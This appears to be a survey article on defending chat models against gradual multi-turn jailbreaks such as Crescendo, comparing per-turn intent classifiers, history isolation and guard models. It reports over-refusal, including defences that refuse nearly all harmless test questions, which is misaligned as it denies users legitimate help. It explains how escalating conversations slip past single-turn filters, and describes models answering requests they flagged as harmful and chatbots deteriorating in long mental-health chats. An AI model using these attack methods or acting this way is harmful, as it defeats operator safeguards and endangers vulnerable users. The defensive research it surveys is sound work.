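# Per-turn intent classification and conversation-history isolation as defences against gradual jailbreaks

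## Gradual jailbreaks and the two defences

A gradual jailbreak is an attempt to get a forbidden answer from a chat model over several messages, each of which may look harmless. Some defences change how developers train the model, while two others act on the conversation. A per-turn intent classifier is a model or rule that labels or scores the purpose of each turn as it arrives, with or without the earlier conversation as context. History isolation is any rule that stops some or all earlier turns from influencing a later answer or safety judgement. The two can conflict, because a classifier often needs the messages that isolation removes.

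Researchers at Microsoft named Crescendo, a widely cited gradual jailbreak, in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). *Defensive M2S* (2026) reports that the CoSafe study, also from 2024, measured attack success rates of 14% to 56% across models. Most of the defences date from 2025 and 2026. *D-Judge* (2026) describes two of them: Temporal Context Awareness (2025), which adds up risk across turns, and the Neural Barrier Function (2026), which treats a dialogue as a system that changes over time and tries to keep it out of unsafe states.

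### How a chat model carries a conversation

The language model behind a chat assistant normally keeps no memory between answers. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so the application has to send the earlier messages along with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to do the same with Claude models. A beta feature lets Anthropic's server keep the conversation, so that the application sends only what is new.

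In symbols:

r_t = M(H_(t-1), p_t)

Here t is the turn number, p_t is the user's new message, M is the model and r_t is its answer. H_(t-1) is the conversation history, which is all the earlier turns that the model receives with the new message. A turn is a user message and its answer. Each turn adds that pair to the end of the history, so H_t is H_(t-1) followed by (p_t, r_t). The initial history, H_0, is either empty or holds the operator's standing instructions. In *SoK*, a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) write the same loop with r_t as a random draw, since a model can answer the same input in different ways.

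Because H in the formula includes the model's own answers, a user can build the next request on text the model has just written. The application chooses what to send as H. Anthropic's guide points out that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, and Google's *Manage application history* advises developers to select the relevant parts of a long history, for instance by keeping only the last N turns or by sending a summary. Google gives this advice to save space, but it means that many applications already edit H before the model receives it. History isolation requires only this kind of editing.

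### What makes a jailbreak gradual

Microsoft (2024) defines an AI jailbreak as "a technique that can cause the failure of guardrails". Guardrails are the measures that hold a system to its operator's rules. In Microsoft's examples, the results range in seriousness from a chatbot that talks like a pirate to one that gives detailed instructions for illegal activities.

A single-message jailbreak makes the whole attempt in one message. A gradual jailbreak spreads it over a series of messages, and an adaptive attacker chooses each new message after seeing how the model and its defences responded to the last. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues call an attack multi-turn only if it includes at least two attacker messages and the model's answers to them, or several coordinated conversations. One long message containing an invented dialogue does not qualify. They count an attack as successful if a judge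 scores the output at or above a set threshold for the forbidden aim at any turn before a fixed limit, so the defence has to hold at every turn. They also found planned escalation far more effective than repeating a refused request at comparable length, which means that persistence alone does not explain the danger.

A filter that reads one message at a time is poorly suited to stopping gradual jailbreaks. Its verdict depends only on the current message, p_t, so it must give the same verdict on the same message whatever came before. The clearest example is a request to expand on the previous answer, which may come from a student in one conversation and complete a forbidden answer in another. The filter will be wrong about one of them. Better training on single messages cannot remove this error, because the input does not contain the information that separates the two cases.

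Microsoft had this problem when it tried to protect its products against Crescendo. Its standard filter checked each prompt for harmful intent, but no individual prompt was a threat by itself. Keywords did not help either. According to Microsoft, the model had nothing unusual to react to, since each request went only slightly beyond what it had just written. Crescendo became significantly less effective when the company passed the whole prior conversation to its existing detectors, without otherwise improving them. Microsoft's account gives no figure for the improvement.

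In *SpecGuard*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four open guard models (separate models that screen the messages or answers of a main model) on 10,075 dialogues. The guard models judged every turn alone, and a dialogue counted as detected if any of its turns raised an alarm. They caught between 5.6% and 62.7% of the harmful dialogues, depending on the guard model and the test set. SpecGuard, a monitor that checks the dialogue against written rules about what may follow what, caught 90.7% to 98.4%. Part of that gap may come from something other than the use of conversation history, since SpecGuard differs from the guard models in almost every respect and Li, Chen and colleagues were testing their own system.

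A cleaner test keeps the detector fixed and changes only its input. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, tested a detector that measures whether a text is closer to known harmful or known harmless examples. It classified more conversations correctly when it read all the user's messages so far than when it read only the latest one. The attacks in that test hide words with substitution ciphers and split the instructions across turns, so the result supports reading the history when an attack is divided in this way. It applies less directly to slow persuasion, which is better tested on conversations that people wrote by hand. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes one such collection, MHJ, which contains 537 conversations.

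### Where each defence acts

A classifier can be written as a second function, C, which takes some combination of p_t, r_t and H and returns a verdict: allow, warn or refuse. C's possible inputs depend partly on when it runs. Before the model answers, C can use only the history and the new message. Afterwards it can also use the answer, and a harmful answer is often easier to recognise than a harmless-looking request for it.

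Checking the model's answer helps only if the system can still withhold it. SpecGuard holds each candidate answer in a private buffer and releases it if no rule matches. All its rules require some substantive content from the model, so a harmful request that the model refuses does not set off an alarm. *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores the new request from 1 to 5 and judges the history separately. The outcome is a normal answer, an answer under safety constraints, or a refusal. Unlike SpecGuard, this system checks the model's answer after the user has received it, and the check raises the risk score only at the next turn. This avoids the overhead of generating text and then filtering it, but it assumes that one partly helpful answer does little harm in itself. That assumption seems reasonable early in a slow attack and much less so at the turn that supplies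 the last missing piece.

History isolation leaves M and C as they are and changes their input. In place of H_(t-1) the model receives a reduced version, H′_(t-1):

r_t = M(H′_(t-1), p_t)

The reduced history might hold the last few turns, a summary, or nothing. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025), an overview of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), gives the basic rationale. Crescendo relies on accumulated context, so models that retain no history or have short context windows are "inherently more resistant" to it. This argument comes from how the attack works, without measurements, but it is hard to dispute in the extreme case. If H′ is empty, earlier turns cannot influence the answer. However, a model without history cannot answer an ordinary follow-up question.

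Isolation can also apply to the classifier. In pretext stripping, the classifier judges the latest request again without the earlier conversation, so that a reassuring story from previous turns cannot affect the verdict. This works when the latest message still reveals what the user wants on its own. Otherwise, the classifier receives the same input on which Microsoft's single-prompt filter failed.

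A system can give M and C different histories. An application could send a short H′ to the model and the full H to a separate guard model, which would limit the influence of earlier turns on the answer while keeping them available as evidence. The guard model would then be exposed to the whole conversation, including any text the attacker wrote to mislead a model. Microsoft argues that a separate AI detection system avoids the influence of malicious instructions. Separation protects the detector from instructions it never receives, but how well it protects a detector that reads the same text as the model has to be tested.

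### Observation scope

How much a safety mechanism can see is its observation scope. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three:

- At turn scope, the mechanism inspects the current message, the current answer or their immediate surroundings.
- At session scope, it inspects the full history of one session, that is, one continuous conversation.
- At the scope of linked sessions, it can connect several conversations and examine them jointly, which it needs when an attacker divides the aim among them.

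A mechanism's scope limits what it can detect, but does not guarantee that it will detect everything within that scope. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that even when guard models receive the full history, their verdicts do not refer to the order of the turns or the relations between them. Isolation further limits what a mechanism can detect. For example, a monitor built to read whole sessions cannot do so if the application passes it only the last three turns.

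The deployed monitor also has a different task from the judge that scores attacks in an experiment. The judge is given the forbidden aim and only has to decide whether the output meets it, while the monitor has to infer from the conversation whether there is a forbidden aim, usually before the attack has finished. A judge's reliability in recognising successful jailbreaks is therefore not evidence that a monitor could have stopped them.

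### How researchers count success and error

Four measures recur in the literature. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | The share of attempted jailbreaks that a judge counts as successful | 12 successes in 100 attempts: 12% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | The share of harmless turns or conversations that a defence flags | 10 flags on 200 harmless conversations: 5% |
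| F1 score | The harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items flagged) | 80 of 100 harmful conversations flagged, with 10 false alarms: precision 89%, recall 80%, F1 0.84 |
| Over-refusal | The share of harmless requests that the system refuses | 18 refusals of 200 harmless requests: 9% |

ASR differs from recall because an attack that the classifier misses can still fail if the main model refuses. Over-refusal likewise differs from the false-positive rate because a model refuses some harmless requests even without a classifier. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B with no defence refused 9.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set whose safe questions contain alarming words. With THRD, it refused 12.4%.

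A low ASR means little without the refusal rate on harmless requests. Ma and colleagues took SAGE, a defence designed for single messages, and applied it at every turn to the model Llama-3-8B. Against X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, it cut the ASR on one set of harmful requests from 86.7% to 17.5%. But it also raised the refusal rate on the harmless questions in XSTest from 16.0% to 99.6%.

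A filter's false-positive rate per turn is different from its rate per conversation. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports a guard model with an F1 of 95.26% and a false-positive rate of 4.00% on single prompts, in a benchmark built to provoke false alarms. If a filter with that error rate checked every message of a harmless ten-turn conversation, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34%. Real errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure.

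The choice of threshold can also cause false alarms, which *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) counted per session. One detector, using a threshold carried over from a different dataset, flagged all 120 harmless sessions. Another version, with its threshold set on new data, flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of about 1,000 ordinary chat sessions, depending on which edition of the calibration data was used.

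The F1 score also changes with the proportion of harmful items in the test, even if the classifier stays the same. The classifier in the table catches 80% of harmful conversations and flags 5% of harmless ones. If it is given 100 harmful conversations and 10,000 harmless ones, it raises 80 correct alarms and 500 false ones. Precision drops from 89% to 14%, and F1 from 0.84 to 0.24. Li, Chen and colleagues tested SpecGuard on sets including SafeDialBench, in which 2,005 of the 3,639 English dialogues are harmful. Precision would be far lower on a service whose users are mostly harmless than on such a test.

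## How earlier turns change the model's next answer

Classifiers that read the history and rules that remove it are both based on the assumption that earlier turns affect what the model does next. There are three rival explanations for why a conversation can succeed where a single request fails. Length alone may weaken the model's safeguards, the content and order of the earlier turns may make the last request look acceptable, or the conversation may just give the attacker more attempts.

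The right defence depends on why gradual jailbreaks succeed. If they succeed because the conversation is long, almost any shortening of the history should help. If they succeed because of the content and order of the turns, it matters which turns the application removes, and a classifier has to assess the turns together. If they succeed mostly because attackers make more attempts, limiting attempts might help more than per-turn classification or history isolation.

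### Length alone

Evidence on how context length affects safety comes mainly from long documents. *LongSafety* (2025) took 200 test cases with more than 8,000 words of context and built shorter versions from the paragraphs most relevant to the safety issue. The Llama 3.1 models gave fewer safe answers as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less safe with the shortest context, about 500 words, than with none, but longer contexts made little further difference.

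Input length is a poor explanation of the GPT-4o result, since 500 words is short for that model. The researchers also added the most relevant paragraphs first, so the drop came with the first material on the sensitive topic. The steady decline in Llama 3.1 is better evidence that length matters, because the later paragraphs were less relevant.

Extra text can also make models refuse more. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tested agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on inputs padded to different lengths. Refusals rose significantly in some models after a certain amount of padding. Task performance had fallen sharply by the time inputs reached about 100,000 tokens (words or word pieces), even in models that accept more than a million. Most gradual jailbreaks are far shorter than 100,000 tokens.

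### Organised conversations and repeated attempts

When Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared planned escalation with repeated requests of similar length, escalation worked better on all four models, for example by 71% to 18% on GPT-4o. They conclude only that this is consistent with organisation contributing to the result. Their caution is justified because the two kinds of history also differ in the model's replies. Repeating a refused request fills the history with refusals, while escalating slowly fills it with cooperative answers.

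A test of question order gave mixed results. With the number of turns fixed, asking the questions in random rather than escalating order cut the final attack success rate from 96% to 24% on Vicuna-7B, but left it at 100% on Mistral. On Vicuna-7B, repeating only mild questions worked as well as escalating. The random order may therefore have done worse on that model because blunt questions came too early and drew refusals.

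The effect of the number of attempts is also hard to separate from the effects of other parts of an attack. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that published attacks combine a way of writing messages, a way of controlling the conversation and a search budget. One attack may therefore beat another only because its budget is larger.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. When Li, Wulianghai and colleagues made the forbidden requests directly, they succeeded on GPT-4o in 12% of cases. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.88^10, or about 72%, which is almost exactly the success rate of the organised conversations. The real gain from ten attempts would probably be smaller, since some requests may fail every time. Still, the comparison with repeated requests cannot rule this explanation out, because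 the retries took place in one conversation, after the earlier refusals. Testing it would require a comparison with the same number of attempts in fresh sessions.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the relative size of these effects in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built an automated system that steers a conversation towards a violation, then switched off its parts one at a time. On Llama-3-8B, the complete system had a full-violation rate of 94.0%. On the same test set, removing the history lowered this rate by 25.5%, and disabling the retries lowered it by 19.7%. The 25.5% could mean percentage points or a relative fall, but either way the rate was still roughly 70% without any history. Removing the history made the largest difference, but the opening frame and repeated attempts were enough to produce most of the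 violations without it.

### What changes inside the model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. In Llama-3-8B, the list has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to predict from these numbers whether a text is harmful, and see how its prediction for the same text changes with the conversation around it.

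Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, did this for Crescendo. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version that has circuit breakers, a form of additional training meant to interrupt harmful answers. The training takes examples of harmful text and minimises

ReLU(cos(h_old, h_new))

Here h_old and h_new are the activations for the same text in the original and the retrained model, and cos measures how similar their directions are. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the loss is zero once the two directions are at right angles or further apart. Activations this far from the original block the harmful answer, and the model may produce nonsense instead.

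Circuit breakers work well on single messages. Their developers measured an average attack success rate of 3.8% on single-turn attacks not used in training. Against automated Crescendo attacks, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 54.2%, only ten points below the original model's 64.2%.

To find out why, they studied five successful conversations they had carried out by hand. They kept the final answer fixed and varied k, the number of most recent turns the model received, so that with k = 1 it received only the last message and its answer. They had trained their probe on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and it classified more than 99% of the tokens in a held-out test correctly. As k increased, the probe tended to classify fewer tokens of the final answer as harmful. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped sharply as soon as the model received one earlier turn.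 Since the answer was fixed, the change must have come from the context.

This suggests why a safeguard trained on single requests may not work in a multi-turn conversation. Circuit breakers act on activations that resemble those of harmful single exchanges. In a Crescendo conversation, the forbidden answer produces activations closer to those of harmless exchanges, so circuit breakers may never take effect.

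Bullwinkel and colleagues also put the whole conversation into one user message and got almost the same result, so it made little difference whether the model had written the earlier answers itself. When they hid those answers, the share of harmful tokens rose in some conversations and barely changed in others. A history isolation rule that removes only the model's answers may therefore leave much of the effect in place.

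The study used only five conversations with one attack, and both models come from the same family. The researchers also appear to have split their data by token, which could put parts of the same answer in both the training and test sets and make the probe look more accurate than it is. They warn that the probe may respond to some other difference between single exchanges and Crescendo conversations.

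At first sight, Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, found the opposite: harmful conversations become easier to recognise from the activations as they go on. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters against three automated attacks, using a direction instead of a trained probe:

v = mean(h for harmful cases) − mean(h for harmless cases)

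A conversation counts as more harmful the further its activations lie along v. Husieva and Alvarez measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC rose from the early to the late turns, especially for Crescendo and another attack called ActorAttack. It was generally highest when the model received the full history.

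The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Bullwinkel and colleagues examined the model's answer with a probe trained on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez examined the end of the user's message, and their best direction came from whole conversations. The activations may well contain a usable signal of harm that a detector built on single requests does not measure. Another possible explanation, which Husieva and Alvarez mention, is that the late messages in an attack are more explicit.

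They also found that the harmfulness direction was only weakly aligned with the direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones, which they use as a stand-in for refusal. A model could therefore have a clear internal signal of harm and still answer. For a defence, this means that a better signal of harm leads to a refusal only if something acts on it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured refusal more directly in Llama-3-8B, using a direction in the model's activations that earlier research had linked to refusing. At the final layer, a plain harmful request scored 2.35. In their steered conversations, the score was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the decline came at the first turn, when there was hardly any history, so it looks more like an effect of how the conversation opens than of slow erosion, although they describe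 it as steady. A low score alone would also be a poor way to detect an attack, since harmless technical discussions and creative writing score low too.

Stronger safety training does not necessarily close the gap. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both responded safely to every harmful aim stated directly in the text, but they were less reliable when they had to work out the aim from scattered fragments. The training also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 1.6% in the original model to 41.2% and 36.4% in the two trained versions.

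### Long conversations about mental health

Safeguards may also weaken when no one is trying to break them. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

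OpenAI gave no failure rates with this description. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later said that, by its own figures, an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. The company was still working on the problem in May 2026, when its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risk that emerges over time.

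*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how such conversations develop. One language model played a user with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six intents, such as seeking reassurance or approval for a risky act. Another model rated each of the chatbot's answers from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. The study covered 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, all from 2025 or earlier. Answers were rated more concerning in later turns (p < 0.001), and the rise was steepest for simulated users with mania or psychosis.

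The simulated users in this audit acted partly like attackers. The researchers barred them from directly requesting step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime, but told them to plan messages likely to produce a safety failure. Part of the increase may therefore reflect more pointed messages in later turns. The ratings are also imprecise. When 27 clinicians rated some of the same answers, their scores correlated with the model's at 0.49, although the clinicians agreed with each other even less (0.41).

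The increase did not occur in every conversation. Some stayed at low risk throughout, some became concerning right after the first turn, and others recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02, almost the lowest possible score, though it averaged 1.9 when an OpenAI model played the user and rated the answers. GPT-5 was next, at 3.02. A chatbot can apparently avoid most of the deterioration, at least over ten turns.

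### What the findings establish about cause

Comparing the same request with and without its history can show that context matters, but not which part of it matters. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the final message fixed and edited the earlier conversation. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier parts or removed some of them. It also complied less when they kept the last two parts than when they kept only the last one, which is hard to explain by length alone.

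Inserting a refusal into the history also reduced compliance, especially when the refusal came late in the conversation or replaced the opening. This supports the suspicion that refusals lowered the success rate in the repeated-request test. It also means a history isolation rule could do harm by removing an earlier refusal and keeping the rest.

Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the first chatbot answer to score 7 or higher in a conversation with a safer one, then let the conversation continue. They compared this with a parallel version that kept the original answer. The chatbot's next answer was less concerning after the replacement, and a difference of about 0.4 points persisted over five turns without a significant decline. The effect is small, and some of it may come from the simulated user, who was also responding to a different answer.

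These experiments are good evidence that earlier text changes later answers, but weaker evidence about which property of the text is responsible. Shuffling a conversation changes its order but also makes it less coherent, and the final message may then refer to something that no longer makes sense. To separate the three explanations, an experiment would have to test the same requests and models in organised conversations, in reordered ones, after harmless filler of equal length, and in an equal number of fresh sessions.

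It is even less certain whether the internal signals cause the failures. Husieva and Alvarez describe their analysis as correlational, and Li, Zhang and colleagues edited the text of the conversations, not the activations. To show that a weaker refusal signal causes the failures, researchers would need to change that signal directly during a conversation and see whether the answer changes. The internal measurements also come only from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they may not hold for the much larger models behind the main commercial chatbots.

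## Classifying the intent of a single turn

The simplest per-turn intent classifier judges one message at a time, with or without its answer. Its developers must first decide whether it should label the message's topic, the user's purpose, or the harm an answer could enable. These labels often agree, but many harmless questions have an alarming topic.

### Topic, purpose and harm

A topic classifier would flag the question "Which household cleaners should never be mixed?" because it is about toxic chemicals. A purpose classifier should let it through, because people usually ask it to avoid an accident. A harm classifier should too, because the answer is a short list of warnings that manufacturers already print on the bottles. A later message asking how to make the effect worse would have the same topic but much greater potential for harm.

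Topic is the easiest of the three to recognise, but a topic filter also blocks chemistry teachers and worried parents. Purpose is closer to what operators care about, but a message gives only indirect evidence of it, and users can lie. Harm depends less on who is asking, since detailed instructions for a weapon are dangerous whatever reason the user gives, but it is hard to decide how much detail is too much. In the tests for *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers for weapons-related requests, graders checked how many expected points an answer covered, how technical it was and whether it gave concrete steps.

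*Useless but Safe?* (2026) separates the effect of purpose from that of topic by giving 14 models a query that seems harmful, once alone and once with the user's harmless purpose stated. The topic is the same in both versions, so any consistent difference between the answers must come from the stated purpose.

Guard models often combine these labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of guard models from the Qwen Team. Their policy covers user messages that raise potentially harmful topics or try to obtain unsafe answers, and answers from the main model that contain harmful information or advice. An "unsafe" verdict on a request may therefore mean only that the topic is sensitive, while the same verdict on an answer means that the guard model judged its content harmful.

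### From a written policy to an action

Building a classifier starts with a written policy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default harm categories for the guard model Llama Guard 4, from violent crimes to abuse of code interpreters, and developers can replace them with their own. Developers then choose the labels. Many guard models use only "safe" and "unsafe", but Qwen3Guard adds "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's rules.

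The Qwen Team then assembled 1.19 million training examples, about 41% of them user messages and 59% answers. They used language models to write examples for each category and paired harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. For example, they paired a request to make a bomb with a request to make a cake so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

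Such pairs control for wording but not for topic, since a cake recipe is obviously harmless. The question about cleaners calls for harder examples, which are harmless but sound dangerous. According to *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue page for an earlier Meta guard model, Meta added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false positives.

The Qwen Team had several models vote on labels for more than a million examples, because labelling them by hand would be slow. On a validation set, these labels matched human labels with an F1 score above 0.9. To find controversial examples, the team split the data into halves, trained a stricter and a more lenient model on each half, and applied both to the other half. It labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The label therefore marks examples whose verdict depends on how strict the classifier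 is, and is not evidence about the user's purpose.

Developers can fine-tune a guard model on these examples, or skip the training and prompt a general model with the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an approach between the two, in which a model is trained to reason from whatever policy the developer supplies along with the text to be classified. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer edits the policy text instead.

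This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message is slow. In some of its launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing power. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs a small, fast classifier to find content on the topic, then has a reasoning model judge whether that content is harmful.

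Many classifiers produce a score s(x) for a text x, and the system flags the text if

s(x) ≥ τ

Lowering the threshold τ catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. A developer with access to the model's word probabilities could use the probability of "unsafe" as a score, but not every tool exposes it. For example, the wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *Llama Guard* returns no score.

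Qwen3Guard offers a cruder threshold. In strict mode it treats controversial content as unsafe, and in loose mode as safe. Switching the largest model from strict to loose raises its F1 score on one set of user messages, ToxicChat, from 68.9 to 82.8, but lowers it on another, Aegis, from 91.4 to 76.0. The people who labelled the two sets evidently had different standards for what counts as unsafe, so neither mode is more accurate on both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the better mode for each set in its average of 90.0, but an operator has to choose a mode before knowing which will work better.

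The operator chooses whether the system responds to flagged text by refusing, warning the user, or passing the text to a slower, more accurate check. If it only passes the text on, a false alarm uses some computing time and the user notices little, so the threshold for flagging can be much lower.

### The request, the answer, or both

A classifier that receives only the request has to predict what the answer will contain, while one that receives only the answer may misclassify it. For example, an answer can look harmless if the request defined code words for dangerous materials.

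In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier system, which used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt by itself, then judges the answer in its full conversational context while the main model is still writing it.

They tested the change by having people try to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of the eight questions, each scoring at least half as well as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries with the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 with the exchange classifier, less than half the earlier rate.

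The counts are small, however. The earlier rate would predict about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and chance would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the earlier system did, which may explain part of the improvement. A stronger reason to read the request and answer together is that an answer in substitute terms cannot be understood without the request.

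The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the earlier system, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to use it less. In their final system, a probe monitors every exchange using the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. If its score exceeds a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also judges the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

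z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

Each z is a logit, the raw score before it is converted to a probability. Combining the logits helps because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. The final system uses 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier system, and about a fortieth of what the exchange classifier needed by itself. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

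Anthropic ran this system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, which Cunningham and colleagues contrast with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The difference is smaller in their own comparison of systems, where the rate was 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.038% for the exchange classifier. The main advantage of the final system is therefore that it needs less compute. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not a false-positive rate. It is also weak evidence of how often a filter for all kinds of harm would refuse, because these classifiers cover only weapons of these kinds.

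### What guard models read by default

Meta's template for the guard model Llama Guard 4 has room for earlier turns, but its instructions limit the verdict to "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the model. The developer must leave out the answer when checking a request, and include both when checking an answer. Earlier turns can influence the verdict, but the guard model has no instruction to decide whether the conversation as a whole is heading towards a forbidden answer.

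The main version of Qwen3Guard similarly receives the dialogue as context and judges the latest user message or the answer. Mozilla.ai's guide to *Qwen3Guard-Stream* describes a second version that judges the user's prompt as a whole and then the answer token by token, so an application can stop an answer partway. The template for a guard model from NVIDIA accepts a user prompt with or without an answer, over one or several turns. Developers can give OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard a single message, an answer or a full chat.

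The software around a guard model may reduce its input further. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for *Llama Guard* accepts one string for the user's prompt and an optional one for the answer. A developer who passes only the latest message gets a single-turn classifier, even though Meta's template allows for conversation history. Determining what a deployed guard model receives therefore requires checking what the application sends as well as the model's documentation.

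### General models and purpose-built guards

In 2025, general models given a short prompt seemed to be better classifiers than purpose-built supervision systems. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five purpose-built systems with six general models, which were asked whether a message was harmful. The test covered single requests, both plain and disguised. All six general models ranked above the purpose-built systems on a score that combines detection with false positives. GPT-4 came first with 0.926 and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The best purpose-built system, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 with a false-positive rate of 18.9%.

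The gap was clearer for some models than for others. Mistral Large, the weakest general model, scored 0.825, and its margin of error overlapped almost completely with NeMo's. NeMo also relied on a general model, GPT-3.5, but with a more elaborate prompt.

Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models sometimes answer requests they have classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to 30% of cases and Mistral Large in more than half. This fits Husieva and Alvarez's finding that the internal signals of harm and of refusal are only weakly aligned. A separate classification step could therefore help even if the same model both classifies the request and responds to it.

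A larger test, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), has since narrowed the 2025 conclusion. It compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On plainly harmful requests and answers, the best purpose-built guards matched the best general models and typically ran about five times as fast. Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests without flagging any of the 300 harmless ones. However, the dataset leaves out borderline requests, so it does not show how well either kind of classifier would handle the question about household cleaners.

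Results differed for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, which Waibl and colleagues labelled harmless because they wanted to measure intent. The median purpose-built detector flagged 50.4% of these requests, compared with 14.2% for the median general model. Many detectors had apparently learned to recognise the style of jailbreaks, which is a fourth property besides topic, purpose and harm. Detectors that rely on style could miss gradual jailbreaks, whose messages may have none of the usual features of a jailbreak.

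Newer or larger general models mostly produced fewer false alarms without detecting many more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless requests, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but its detection rate was almost the same (77.7% against 76.6%). Neither benchmark covers multi-turn attacks, so a model that ranks high on them may still perform poorly on conversations.

### A single-request detector applied to dialogue

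*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, by Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, tested directly what happens when a detector built for single requests has to judge conversations. The detector, GradSafe, uses the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each of its weights would affect the probability of a given reply. GradSafe adds a short agreeing reply to the user's message and computes the gradient for a selected set of weights. Harmful messages tend to produce gradients that point in a similar direction. The score is

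S(x) = cos(∇L(x, y), g)

Here x is the message, y is the agreeing reply, L measures how improbable y is under the model, given x, and g is the average gradient for known harmful messages. A score closer to 1 means a closer match to g. The method needs no generated text, so it can run before the model answers.

Sheta and colleagues applied GradSafe to conversations by scoring the latest W user messages at each turn and keeping the highest score. With W = 1, the detector scores each message by itself. They never included the model's answers. The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, the 537 human-written attacks in MHJ and two sets of harmless conversations. One set had 183 conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro about subjects like cooking and travel. The other had 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, a collection of chat logs, matched in length to the attacks.

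With a window of three messages, the AUROC was 0.98 against the synthetic conversations and 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones, which would make the detector unusable.

Some of this loss may come from the data. The synthetic conversations were mostly two turns long, and a longer conversation has more chances to produce one high score. The WildChat conversations also included some jailbreak attempts, which the researchers kept and counted as harmless. Neither point justifies keeping the original threshold, because operators also have to handle long conversations and odd messages.

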